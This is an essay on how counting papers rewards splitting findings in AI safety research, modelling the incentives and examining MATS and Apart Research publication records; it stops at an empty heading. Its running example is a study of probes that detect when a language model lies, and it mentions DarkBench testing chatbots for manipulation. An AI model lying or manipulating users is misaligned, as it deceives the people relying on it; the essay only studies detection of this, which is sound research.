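# Paper counts, split findings and low-value preprints in AI safety research

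## Papers, preprints and what it means to split a finding

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they pursue goals that nobody intended. Its researchers work at universities, AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits. Many newcomers enter through a fellowship, which lasts weeks or months and provides a mentor, a project and often a stipend. Foundations, government bodies and individual donors pay for much of this work, and fellowships and research groups often tell these funders how many papers they have produced. Researchers can raise that number without learning anything more by splitting one finding across several papers. Critics complain that the field produces too many low-value papers, while others see real progress in the rising output.

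Funders look at papers because they cannot see the reduction in risk they are paying for. The worst harms have not happened, and if they never do, nobody will be able to say which project helped. A useful technique may take years to reach a working system, and the engineers who adopt it may never say where they got it. Some of the best results show that a promising method fails, and other people quietly stop relying on it. An able participant in a fellowship might also have done the same work without the program. A paper, by contrast, has a title, a date and a list of authors, and papers are easy to count. This pressure exists in other sciences too. In *Portrait of the journal as a young adult*, the editors of a scientific journal complained that they often receive fragments of studies, and gave funding agencies' "demands for tangible products" as one reason.

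### How AI safety researchers publish

Much of the field's work first appears as a forum post, either on LessWrong, a public discussion site, or on the AI Alignment Forum, which has its own membership but runs on the same database. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, every post there also appears on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the forum. The forum promises non-members a decision on their posts within three days, and LessWrong shows the posts during the wait and regardless of the decision. Nobody has to check the experiments before a post appears, so any checking happens in the comments. A former neuroscientist, commenting under the LessWrong post *Publish or perish*, thought this far better than journal review, because experts discuss journal articles in private and blog posts in public. That is a fair point about posts that attract expert readers,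 but a post with no comments may not have been checked at all.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly without needing peer review, the process in which other researchers judge a work before publication. Preprints usually go on arXiv, a free server that covers physics, mathematics, computer science and some neighboring fields. Volunteer moderators check whether a submission is in the right subject area and would interest professional researchers. According to the server's page *Volunteer Moderators*, if a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes up. Moderators do reject some work, and form can matter as well as substance. They twice refused a well-regarded forum post on how neural networks learn, first as a plain PDF and then with proper scientific typesetting. Some preprints do need peer review: The Decoder reported that arXiv now requires proof that a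 journal or conference has accepted a computer-science review article or position paper before posting it. This rule doesn't cover ordinary research papers.

Workshops are small meetings that run alongside a large conference, usually with lighter review. A typical venue for safety researchers is the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers the study of what goes on inside a neural network. In the call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the organizers set a deadline of May 8, promised decisions by June 12, and welcomed work at any stage. The workshop is "non-archival", meaning that it publishes no permanent proceedings, so authors can generally submit the same work to a conference later. This suits newcomers who want early feedback, but it also means that a workshop paper may be a draft of another paper on the same publication list.

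The most demanding review in common use is at the main machine learning conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. At ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. ICML expects an area chair, who oversees the reviewers, to weigh the paper's contribution against earlier work and recommend acceptance or rejection. Authors can answer criticism in a written rebuttal. For accepted papers, ICML now publishes the reviews, the rebuttal and the original submission, so outsiders can see what the reviewers objected to. Reviewers still work mainly from the text and do not normally rerun the experiments. Journals matter less in this field, although *An Alignment Journal* announces plans for a peer-reviewed one devoted to alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend.

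One project can quite properly pass through all of these stages. The trouble starts when somebody counts the stages.

### Splitting and the least publishable unit

Splitting, or "salami slicing", means dividing one finding or study into several papers that add little to one another. An author who splits as far as possible ends up with papers of about one "least publishable unit", the smallest amount of material that can pass as a paper.

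Richardson, in *Recent encounters with atom-thin salami slicing*, traces "least publishable unit" to a 1981 article in *Science*, Broad's *The publishing game*, and the salami metaphor to a 1982 editorial in *Geoscience Canada*. The Hungarian Stalinist Mátyás Rákosi had earlier used the metaphor for the way he broke up a rival party. According to the summary in *Evaluation by Citation*, Broad reported that papers were getting shorter, that author lists were getting longer, partly through gratuitous additions, and that scientists preferred four short papers to one long one. Eugene Garfield, who had long studied scientific journals, later wrote about "salami science" in *Opting Out of the Numbers Game* and blamed it on the pressure to publish in quantity.

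Splitting a finding across several papers gives an author a longer publication list and lets the first part come out before the rest of the work exists. It is worse for readers. An article in Physics Today (1993) pointed out that every installment has to repeat the background, which makes the series longer than a single paper, and that readers may wait years for the end. Its author knew of at least 11 papers that the same people had published over seven years on a single set of solid-state data, when one or two would have been enough.

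Richardson has collected newer cases. In one, largely the same group of authors published six articles in the same journal within four months, all under the same ethics approval number. Each article related different jawbone measurements from dental X-rays to the patient's sex and, in some articles, age. Most used 500 images.

### Telling splitting from legitimate division

One project can legitimately produce several papers. Chau, Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues (2026), in *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*, ask whether each paper addresses a distinct question, whether it contributes meaningful new knowledge, and whether its authors openly identify the parent study and related papers. Their model case is RAPIDO, a trial of treatment for rectal cancer. Its investigators reported separately on whether the treatment worked, whether hospitals could deliver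 it safely, whether the scans met the required standard, how patients fared in daily life, and how often the cancer had returned after five years. The five-year results were not yet available when the first paper was published. Chau and colleagues also warn against packing every result into one article and burying the main one.

University guidance is similar. Florida State University's *The Pressure to Publish* accepts several articles from one project if the project was large and fell into natural segments, and if the authors refer to each article in the others. COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, advised on a case in which researchers had tested one set of samples for two organisms and written two papers. Members of its council said that having two students who each need a publication "is not a strong rationale" for splitting the work.

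Cross-citation matters because readers who do not know that two papers share data will mistake them for independent confirmation. Chau and colleagues cite a case of covert duplicate publication that led analysts who pooled the published results to overestimate a treatment's benefit by 23%. Cross-citation lets readers count five papers split from one study as a single study, but it does not make any of the papers more substantial.

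Whether a question is "distinct" is a matter of judgment, and researchers disagree. In *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues (2021) analyzed 7,291 completed questionnaires from all disciplines. They described splitting as something done to boost publication credits "at the expense of scientific quality", yet more than 35% of respondents found it only somewhat problematic or not problematic at all. About 8% admitted to doing it in the previous three years. The case for leniency is that the same information reaches the public whether it appears in one paper or four. Kaiser and colleagues accept that the content may well be true, but object that splitting makes a unified piece of research harder to take in and exaggerates the work behind a list of publications.

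### How a count rises without new knowledge

Besides splitting a finding, researchers can increase their publication count by listing a single project at several stages, as a forum post, a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper. Each entry is genuine, but all four may report the same findings.

Authors can also repeat a study with small changes. Kostoff, in a 2006 study that *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarizes, searched published articles on fractals for redundancy. Outright duplicates were rare, but sets of papers on one problem that differed only in a detail, such as the range of a parameter, were far more common. Richardson found eight medical articles that use the same procedure, a tally of first authors' gender, on different small topics. One topic had produced only 138 articles since 1973. The organizers of ICML call such series "thinly sliced contributions",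 a term that Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues introduced in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*.

Adding co-authors, by contrast, lengthens people's publication lists without increasing the number of papers. Sometimes the addition is improper. About 11% of the Norwegian respondents to Kaiser and colleagues admitted to gift authorship, which means naming an author who made no significant contribution. But honest co-authorship also inflates a program's total if the program adds up its participants' lists without removing duplicates.

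An invented example shows how these combine. Three fellows spend twelve weeks on probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and ask whether a probe can detect when the model is lying. They train probes on lies about geography in three models, A, B and C. The probes catch about 90% of such lies in each model. On lies about the model's own actions they do little better than chance. The honest entry in the program's report is one output: a study of lie-detecting probes in three models, with links to its various versions. The same twelve weeks can also yield this list:

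| Entry | What it contains | How it raises the count |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Early results on model A | Early stage of the model A preprint |
| Model A preprint | Probes catch 90% of lies about geography | One slice of the full study |
| Workshop paper | The model A preprint, cut to four pages | Same work at another venue |
| Models B and C preprint | Same method, similar results | Near-identical variation |
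| "Limits of probes" preprint | Probes fail on lies about the model's own actions | Splitting |

A funder who followed the links would find five real documents. If each of the three fellows lists all five and the program adds up the lists, the total is fifteen. Worse, someone who reads only the model A preprint will conclude that probes catch lies, because the failure that limits this claim is in a different paper.

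Two outputs would be a fair count if the fellows had spent another six months running new experiments to find out why the probes fail, and had cited the original study. If an unconnected team had tested models B and C, its paper would be a useful replication, because different people would have checked the result.

### Growth, low quality and AI-written text

People who complain about a flood of papers often confuse splitting with three other things. The first is growth in volume. More papers appear when more people join a field, even if nobody splits a finding. Cordero, de León-Rodriguez and colleagues (2016), in *Life Science's Average Publishable Unit Has Increased over the Past Two Decades*, counted the figures and tables in 1,464 articles from ten leading journals. The average rose from about 7 per article in 1993 to about 14 in 2013. The study shows that papers need not shrink as a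 literature grows, but it doesn't show that splitting was rare, because nearly all of the increase was in supplementary files and leading journals are unlikely places to find the thinnest papers.

Low quality is a separate fault from splitting. A paper can report a whole project and still be worthless because the experiment was bad, and a careful team can split a sound study into four sound papers. A reviewer's low score is therefore weak evidence of splitting unless the reviewer objected to overlap with the team's other work.

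An AI-text score is the share of a paper's text that a detector classifies as AI-written. It measures style and cannot show whether the authors published the same experiment elsewhere. A researcher may use a language model to polish the English of an original and substantial study, and researchers were splitting findings across papers decades before language models could write. Chau and colleagues say that generative AI and paper mills, businesses that sell manufactured papers and places on author lists, should not be conflated with the fragmentation of evidence. Agarwal and colleagues also name low-quality AI-generated submissions and thin slicing as separate abuses, though they think AI tools have increased the volume of low-value submissions. A rise in AI-text scores would not establish that easier writing encourages splitting, though the link is plausible.

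To find splitting, someone has to compare papers by the same people. For medical trials, Chau and colleagues suggest looking for shared registration numbers, overlapping recruitment periods, similar sample sizes and common authors. They caution that no single match proves that two papers share data. In AI safety, similar signs would be the same models, datasets and code in papers released a few weeks or months apart by some of the same authors.

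## Why counting papers rewards splitting them: a model with numbers

Suppose the three fellows with the lie-detecting probes have finished their experiments. They can write one paper, which a conference will accept with probability *p*₁, or split the finding into *k* papers, each accepted with probability *p*ₖ. An evaluator who counts acceptances will credit them, on average, with *p*₁ papers in the first case and *k* × *p*ₖ in the second, so splitting raises their expected count whenever *k* × *p*ₖ is greater than *p*₁.

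This condition is easy to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and each of three slices has a 40% chance. The expected number of acceptances is 0.5 for the single paper and 1.2 for the slices. Splitting would still yield more expected acceptances if each slice's chance were much lower, as long as it stayed above one in six.

How well splitting protects against ending up with no acceptances depends on how closely the three decisions are linked. If they are independent, the chance that all three papers fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, which leaves a 78% chance of at least one acceptance. In practice the decisions would be linked, because the papers share a method and its weaknesses. If the three were always accepted or rejected together, the chance of at least one acceptance would be only 40%, lower than the whole paper's. The expected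 count would still be 1.2, because linking the decisions doesn't change the average number of acceptances. A fellow who badly needs one acceptance therefore has some reason to hesitate before splitting, but a program that adds up papers over dozens of projects has much less.

If the evaluator counts preprints, the acceptance probabilities hardly matter, because preprint servers post most competent papers. Splitting one study into three slices therefore raises the count from one to three.

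### When judging the best paper changes the answer

Judging each team only by its best paper may remove the incentive to split, depending on what the evaluator means by "best". If the evaluator only checks whether the team has an accepted paper, splitting still does better, with a 78% chance of at least one acceptance from three slices against 50% for the whole paper. The whole paper does better only when each slice's chance of acceptance is below about 21%, the point at which 1 − (1 − *p*ₖ)³ falls below 0.5.

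The rule works much better if the evaluator reads the best paper and judges how much it contributes. If the full study scores 1 and each slice scores some fraction of that, the expected score is 0.5 for the whole paper and 0.78 times the fraction for the slices. The whole paper therefore scores higher if a slice is worth less than about 64% of the full study. If a slice is worth a third, the slices' expected score is only 0.26. But the evaluator has to notice that the paper is a slice. Someone who sees only the slice on lies about geography may score it far too high.

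### Lost weeks, and the cost to other people

Every write-up takes time away from research. Suppose that each takes two weeks. In a 12-week fellowship, one paper leaves ten weeks for research and three papers leave six. If each slice's chance of acceptance falls in proportion, from 40% to 24%, the results look like this:

| What the evaluator rewards | One paper | Three papers | Three papers, after losing four weeks of research |
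|---|---|---|---|
| Number of preprints | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected number of acceptances | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| At least one acceptance | 50% | 78% | 56% |
| Value of the best accepted paper, if a slice is worth a third of the study | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Under a plain count, splitting still scores higher, although the fellows have given up two-fifths of their research. With the whole paper held at 50%, one paper becomes the better choice only once a write-up takes about 2.7 weeks. At that point, the fellows who split would have less than four weeks left for research.

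Splitting a study also gives readers more to read. If the study needs three pages of background and six of results, a single paper takes nine pages, but three papers that each repeat the background take fifteen in total.

Splitting adds even more work for reviewers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) assumes that a review takes three hours. At three reviews per submission, reviewers spend nine hours on the whole paper and 27 on the slices. Researchers also tend to resubmit rejected papers. If the fellows submit each paper up to three times at the same odds, they can expect 2.35 acceptances from the slices and 0.88 from the whole paper, and conferences handle an average of 5.9 submissions instead of 1.75. For ICLR 2027, reviewers had written 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers by early November 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that this took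 about 188 working years, but nobody knows how much of that time went to slices.

### What strengthens the incentive

Perfect reviewers would always reject a paper that reports only a thin slice of a study. If reviewers accepted papers at random, a slice would have the same chance as the full study, and three slices would earn three times as many acceptances on average. The noisier the review, the closer a conference comes to random acceptance.

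Arbuzov and colleagues estimated how noisy peer review is by fitting a simulation to ICLR's first-round ratings. Under 2023 conditions, the simulated conference rejected one in eight of the papers that would rank in the top tenth over many independent reviews. Under 2027 conditions, it rejected one in four. When they reran the 2027 conference with fresh reviewers, only 47% of the accepted papers got in again, compared with the 32% expected by chance. Quality therefore still affects the outcome, but a weak paper has a real chance of acceptance. The simulation leaves out whatever reviewers learn from authors' rebuttals. However, when NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees in 2021, the committees' average scores agreed hardly any better after discussion than before it.

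Noise in peer review can also lead to more noise. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models authors who know roughly how good their manuscript is and submit it to an elite journal only if they expect to gain more than they lose. When review becomes less accurate, authors with weaker manuscripts have better odds, so more of them submit. Editors must then overwork their best reviewers or recruit worse ones, which makes review less accurate again. Each author in the model has one manuscript, but a team that splits its findings across several papers would also add to the reviewers' load.

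A short program adds a deadline. Fellows may apply for their next position within weeks of finishing, and reviewers may see little more than a résumé. A finished slice appears there as a paper, while a better study that needs another four months appears as "in preparation". A faculty member interviewed for *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* (2021) described a similar pressure, weighing how interesting the results were against students' schedules, a judgment "driven by the job-cycle". But short programs also discourage splitting in one way, because each extra write-up takes a larger share of the time.

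Only one of the three fellows can be first author of a single paper, unless they share the position. With three slices, each fellow is first author of one, which has a 40% chance of acceptance. Splitting lowers the chance of an accepted first-author paper from 50% to 40% for the fellow who would have led the single paper, but raises it from zero to 40% for the other two, so two of the three would vote to split.

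### What weakens it

Splitting work into several papers may also split its citations. *Modeling Collaboration in Academia* (2014) analyzes a lone researcher judged by the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. In the model, the researcher has a fixed amount of research potential each year and does best by putting all of it into one paper. That paper gets *h* + 1 citations, just enough to count toward the next level, while papers that share the effort all fall short. By contrast, an astronomer interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) was certain that colleagues deliberately turned one subject into five papers to gain citations. For fellows, the question makes little practical difference, since a month-old preprint has hardly any citations.

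Reputation is probably a stronger deterrent in a small field, where the next employer may know the work. In the same interviews, astronomers said that fear of being called salami slicers could stop people from dividing results even when this would have helped readers. A mentor who reads all the drafts can do even more by insisting on one paper, though a mentor who is a co-author also gains a publication from every slice. Some conferences have capped submissions, which limits *k* directly.

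### Two models of research under pressure to publish

Smaldino and McElreath (2016) showed in *The natural selection of bad science* that counting papers can damage research even if nobody calculates how to raise their count, as the fellows in this example do. They simulated 100 labs in a world where one in ten new hypotheses is true and journals publish every positive new result and no negative ones. Labs that take more care produce fewer false positives but work more slowly. No lab cheats or tries to publish more. After each round, an old lab closes and a new one copies, with small random changes, the methods of whichever lab in a random sample of ten has earned the most from publishing.

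In one comparison using the model's settings, a careful lab starts a study in 62.5% of rounds and wrongly confirms 5% of the false hypotheses it tests. A hasty lab starts one in 76.5% of rounds and wrongly confirms 20%. Both detect 80% of the true hypotheses they test. At these rates, the hasty lab would publish about two and a half times as many new findings, but 69% of them would be false, compared with 36% of the careful lab's. In the full simulation, hasty methods spread until most labs used them.

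Replication slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it. Smaldino and McElreath tried making half of all studies replications, and when a replication failed, the original lab lost 100 times what it had gained from the finding. Effort still fell to its minimum, because a few hasty labs escaped detection and performed best, and other labs copied their methods.

The main result held when Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description. They found a coding error that had kept labs from acting on their own inherited tendency to replicate. In the corrected version, labs first turned almost entirely to quick replications and then to quick new studies, and effort still collapsed. But the decline depends on what labs can do. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*,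 let labs also spend effort on theory to choose hypotheses more likely to be true. Careful laboratory work then returned, even without replication.

Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, modelled how a scientist should divide a fixed budget to advance their career. In their main settings, the budget covers 2,000 data points, and setting up a study uses the equivalent of 20. That is enough for 14 studies of 120 data points each, or 40 studies of 30. The model assumes that journals publish exploratory studies only if the result is statistically significant. Each further publication is worth less than the last, but novel findings are worth extra. The best strategy was to run many small exploratory studies, each with only a 10% to 40% chance of detecting a real effect. About half of the published results would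 then be wrong.

Neither model includes splitting. The researchers in them gain by running studies that are rushed or too small, whereas a team that splits may have run one good study and then divided it into several papers. The models support the more general point that rewarding publications can favor methods that produce more papers and less knowledge.

Higginson and Munafò's results also seem to count against judging people by their best paper. In their model, science suffers when assessors consider only a few papers and prize novelty, because researchers then run many small studies, hoping that one finds something striking. They recommend counting more of each researcher's output and giving less weight to novelty. In the fellowship example, however, the best-paper rule works when the evaluator recognizes a thin paper, whereas Higginson and Munafò's assessors reward a striking result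 whether or not it is true. If false positives earned nothing, the best sample size in their model would be four times as large.

### What happens when writing gets cheaper

If AI tools cut each write-up in the 12-week example from two weeks to half a week, writing three papers instead of one takes one week away from the fellows' research rather than four. The expected number of acceptances from splitting then rises from 0.72 to about 1.1.

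Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, even under the optimistic assumption that AI saves time, costs almost nothing and introduces no errors. A researcher in their model explores an idea, learns what it is worth, and then either drops it or develops it into a paper. Developing it takes some required work, such as figures and formatting, and as much further improvement as the researcher chooses. If AI shortens the required work, weaker projects become worth publishing. Researchers also develop every project less thoroughly, because time spent on the next one is now worth more. If AI speeds up exploration instead, they become choosier about what to publish but still develop it less. Papers become more thorough only when AI speeds up the further improvement. Each project yields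 at most one paper, so the model explains why papers become less thorough, not why researchers split findings across several papers.

Reputation may also do less to deter thin papers when writing takes less effort. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) assumes that authors gain something from every paper, even one that nobody reads, because employers count publications. In this model, halving the effort of writing therefore doubles the output of an author whom readers ignore. Readers have limited attention, so they check a smaller share of papers. They ignore authors with weak reputations, trust those with strong ones, and check only a narrowing range in between. A thin paper that nobody checks can hardly hurt its author's reputation. The process reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

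*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets reviewers adapt as well. Authors choose between papers designed for acceptance and riskier exploratory work, and reviewers choose between careful checking and superficial signs of merit. Papers designed for acceptance take little effort to produce and add to reviewers' load. The added load makes superficial review more tempting, which in turn favors such papers. Under some conditions, the community can settle into either careful or superficial habits, depending on where it starts. A community stuck in superficial habits can keep publishing many papers while their scientific value falls. The model uses illustrative numbers and does not forecast what any real conference will do.

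### Good reasons for short papers

People also publish in pieces for reasons unrelated to paper counts, such as speed. *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* (2015) gives the example of Watson and Crick's paper proposing a structure for DNA, which would have been far more convincing if it had included Meselson and Stahl's later experiment on how DNA copies itself. But other scientists would have waited years for the idea, and could not have tested it or built on it in the meantime. In AI safety, speed matters especially if a finding concerns a model that people are already using.

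A short paper with one claim is also easier to check, and early publication brings feedback while it can still change the work. If the fellows post their results on model A in week four, another researcher may spot a flaw in the test questions before the fellows repeat it on models B and C. According to *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy*, astronomers approve of publishing partial results that bring useful feedback or reach colleagues sooner, but disapprove of slicing up immature results.

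Theorists disagree about how much partial publication helps. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) presents a model in which sharing partial progress is essential for solving large problems as fast as possible, and in which well-chosen rewards for subtasks make sharing worthwhile for everyone. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) modeled researchers who could quit before a problem was solved. Some took credit for the easy stages and quit, although they would have stayed to the end if only a complete solution had earned credit. In that case, publishing in pieces can delay the solution. This is a worry for safety research if the easy stage is showing that a probe works on simple lies and the hard stage is making it work on dangerous ones.

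### How often people split

No model can show how often people behave this way. The arithmetic describes someone who cares only about the count, and most researchers care about other things too. Asking researchers doesn't give a clear answer either. In *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy*, answers about how common salami slicing was ranged from "it rarely happens" to "it happens all the time". An astronomer who wants a longer publication list can always say that they split the work for the reader's benefit, and that may be true.

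Longer publication lists don't settle it either. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, studied more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five fields of science, engineering and health. Recent cohorts appeared on more papers than earlier ones, but they also worked in larger teams. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per researcher was flat or falling. In computer science, *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the growth in papers to growth in the number of authors. Within arXiv's computer science section, however, authors who kept publishing raised their average output by more than 40%, even with credit divided among co-authors. Either splitting or faster research could account for some of that increase.

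## What AI safety fellowships and funders count: evidence from their own records

Splitting a finding into several papers helps a researcher only if somebody counts papers. AI safety fellowships count them, and several cite the totals when recruiting applicants or asking for donations. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) has the most detailed record. It is a 12-week program that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and roughly three-quarters of the fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months.

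### The MATS tracker

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker of alumni papers and citations, with 584 entries from cohorts 5.0 to 9.0. It is one of 31 analyses in a collection by MATS (2026) on how to choose fellows for autumn 2026. The collection is dated May 10, 2026, names no author, and is on a general web-hosting service instead of MATS's own site. It probably comes from inside the program, because it relies on application forms and mentors' ratings that outsiders would not have, but MATS may not have meant it for the public. A remark about something "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI tool wrote part of it, which might explain why the commentary sometimes contradicts the tables.

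| Cohort | Fellows | With at least one publication | Median publications | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 (54%) | 1 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 19 (76%) | 1 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 (62%) | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 (94%) | 3 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 (70%) | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 (48%) | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 (63%) | 1 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 (14%) | 0 | 2.2 |

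Cohort numbers ending in .1 seem to refer to the extension. When MATS invited applications for cohort 9.0, it reported that 75 of 98 researchers were continuing into the extension, and row 8.1 has 75 fellows. The analysis places each person in their latest cohort, so row 8.0 would contain only the people who stopped after the main program. This would also explain why the rows add up to 382 people while the tracker has 584 entries. If the 179 extension fellows each have an entry for both stages, the total is 561, and the other 23 entries could come from people who attended more than one cohort.

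The table is unfair to cohort 9.0, whose fellows had had only about six months to publish, while those in cohort 6.0 had had about two years. It is fairer to compare extension fellows with others in the same cohort. In cohort 6.0, 94% of the extension fellows had published, against 62% of the others. This comparison is still flawed, because the extension fellows also had months of extra funding and support, and the program may have kept the stronger researchers.

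Higher paper counts also don't clearly go with more citations. The two oldest groups have the most citations per fellow and a median of one publication. Cohort 6.1 has the highest median in the table, three, but fewer citations per fellow than either of them. The two groups with a median of zero have the fewest citations, but they are also among the newest. The groups' ages explain most of this pattern. Within cohort 6, where age matters less, the extension fellows have three times the median publications of the other fellows but only about 15% more citations. This could be because some of the additional papers were thin, because they were newer, or because one much-cited paper raised the other fellows' average.

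Splitting itself is invisible in these figures, since a median of three could mean three studies or one study in three slices.

### A score for past publications

MATS has also used papers to judge applicants. Its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that the central review of applications for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 included scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. MATS found that the publication score was the best single predictor of who would publish after the program. It acknowledges that this is unsurprising, because the score is based on whether people have published before, but still recommended keeping the score for autumn 2026.

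The evidence for that recommendation is thin. MATS reports how well its models predict publication as an AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random fellow who published above a random fellow who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. The models scored 0.78 for cohort 8.0 and 0.75 for cohort 9.0, where they could use the publication score, and 0.72 for cohort 6.0 and 0.76 for cohort 7.0, which had no such score. MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build it, which inflates the AUC, and the analysis included only 21 fellows from cohort 8.0.

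MATS's documents conflict on whether past publications predict good work during the fellowship. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* describes the publication score as a consistent predictor of mentors' ratings, but MATS's underlying analysis found that no feature of an application was a strong predictor in all three cohorts it examined.

If reviewers count titles, the score could reward applicants for splitting findings across papers before they reach a fellowship. But the score may now have less influence. For cohort 10.0, MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives a formula for empirical-track applicants that weights research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Publications have no separate weight, though they could still affect the score for research skills.

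### What MATS alumni report

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Asked how the program had helped them, 32 respondents credited greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer. The accompanying commentary puts connections and résumés ahead of skill, which is right only if the 75 mentions of résumés, connections and references are added together. Having MATS on a résumé can also strengthen it, with or without a paper.

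The survey was opt-in, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. All ten respondents from cohorts 5.0 and 5.1 reported a publication, but the tracker lists one for only 33 of the 51 people in those cohorts, even with several more months of data. Ten people is a small sample, but the gap is consistent with the bias MATS described.

The answer also depends on what counts as a publication. Of the 106 respondents whom MATS sorted by cohort, about 64% had published something since the program and about 33% had a paper at a top conference.

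MATS used an even looser standard for publication in an older survey, from 2024. It heard from 72 alumni of its first four programs, 46% of those it could have reached, and reported that 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. Of the respondents, 78% thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, but only 8% thought MATS had made it much better. One credited a job in alignment to the skills and workshop paper gained from the program. Another hoped to do work that connected with other people's, rather than post a write-up that got some upvotes and was then forgotten.

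### The advertised totals

MATS's recruiting notices allow a comparison over about a year. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded figures in the notices.

| Notice | Researchers | Papers | Citations | Papers per 100 researchers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications closing October 2025 | 450+ | 115+ | 5,200+ | 26 | 45 |
| Applications closing January 2026 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 34 | 49 |
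| Applications closing June 2026 | 500+ | 200+ | 12,300+ | 40 | 62 |
| Residency notice, August 2026 | 630+ | 215+ | 17,000+ | 34 | 79 |

Part of the growth in papers may come from a change in wording. MATS counted "arXiv papers" in its first notice, but just "papers" three months later. The fall in papers per researcher at the end was probably because more than a hundred people had just joined the total and had not had time to publish.

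Citations per paper rose by about three-quarters as MATS grew. They should have stagnated or fallen if the growth came mainly from thin papers. Old papers keep collecting citations, so the rise does not prove that the new ones are good. Still, MATS reports an organizational h-index of 59 from roughly 215 papers, and the current figures are hard to reconcile with a program that mostly produces filler. Citations measure attention, and a paper can be cited without making anyone safer.

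MATS also seems to avoid the error of adding up its fellows' publication lists, which would count a shared paper once for each fellow who wrote it. Counted that way, the medians in the tracker imply at least 286 publications from only five of the program's cohorts and their extensions. Around the same time, MATS advertised a little over 200 papers for the whole program. Either the public total counts each shared paper once, or the tracker includes papers that alumni wrote elsewhere and MATS did not claim as its own.

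### Apart Research's price for a paper

Apart Research works mostly online. It runs weekend hackathons, helps promising participants develop a proposal over four to six weeks in what it calls the Studio, and takes some of them into a four-to-six-month fellowship. In a November 2025 appeal to donors, it reported 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed publications, and said that about $5,000 would help a fellow turn a proposal into a conference paper.

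The 105 fellows produced 22 publications, or one for every 4.8 fellows. At $5,000 per fellow, each publication cost about $24,000. In an earlier appeal, in 2025, Apart Research put the price of four peer-reviewed publications at $100,000, or $25,000 each. Neither figure includes the free computing that Apart's partners donate.

Splitting would improve these ratios without any further research:

| Hypothetical case | Publications | Publications per fellow | Cost per publication |
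|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 22 | 0.21 | $23,900 |
| Five of the papers split into three | 32 | 0.30 | $16,400 |
| Every paper split into two | 44 | 0.42 | $11,900 |
| Every paper split into three | 66 | 0.63 | $8,000 |

A donor comparing programs on cost per paper would therefore prefer one that split each study into three papers over one that published each study whole, even if fellows at both had run the same experiments.

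Apart's appeals contain no sign that it did this, and one detail suggests it did not. Both appeals give the total as 22, although the later one updated its figures to November and separately mentions a main-conference paper and at least four workshop papers accepted at NeurIPS since June. An organization trying to raise its count would probably have included them. Apart could still count one project twice, because many Studio proposals have become workshop papers and the fellowship then aims to turn a proposal into a conference paper. Apart does not explain how it counts such projects.

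Apart Research cites placements as well as papers in its case to donors. By November 2025, it had recorded 30 placements at more than 20 organizations, up from 26 in the earlier appeal. One hackathon participant joined METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, largely because of a hackathon project. A former fellow moved from digital forensics to founding a security company. Some of the people placed came through hackathons and may never have been fellows, so dividing 30 by 105 would not give a placement rate.

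Apart also points to uses of its research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office. Its paper DarkBench tests chatbots for manipulative behavior, and led the AI Office to invite Apart's then chief executive to advise on such tests. Another paper criticized Meta's tests for cybersecurity risks in its models, and Apart presented the criticism to Meta's team. Apart's hackathons produced hundreds of test tasks for METR. These results are closer to what a safety donor wants than a publication is. But Apart chose which successes to report, and a donor would still need to know whether Meta changed its tests or the AI Office acted on the advice.

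### What other fellowships promise

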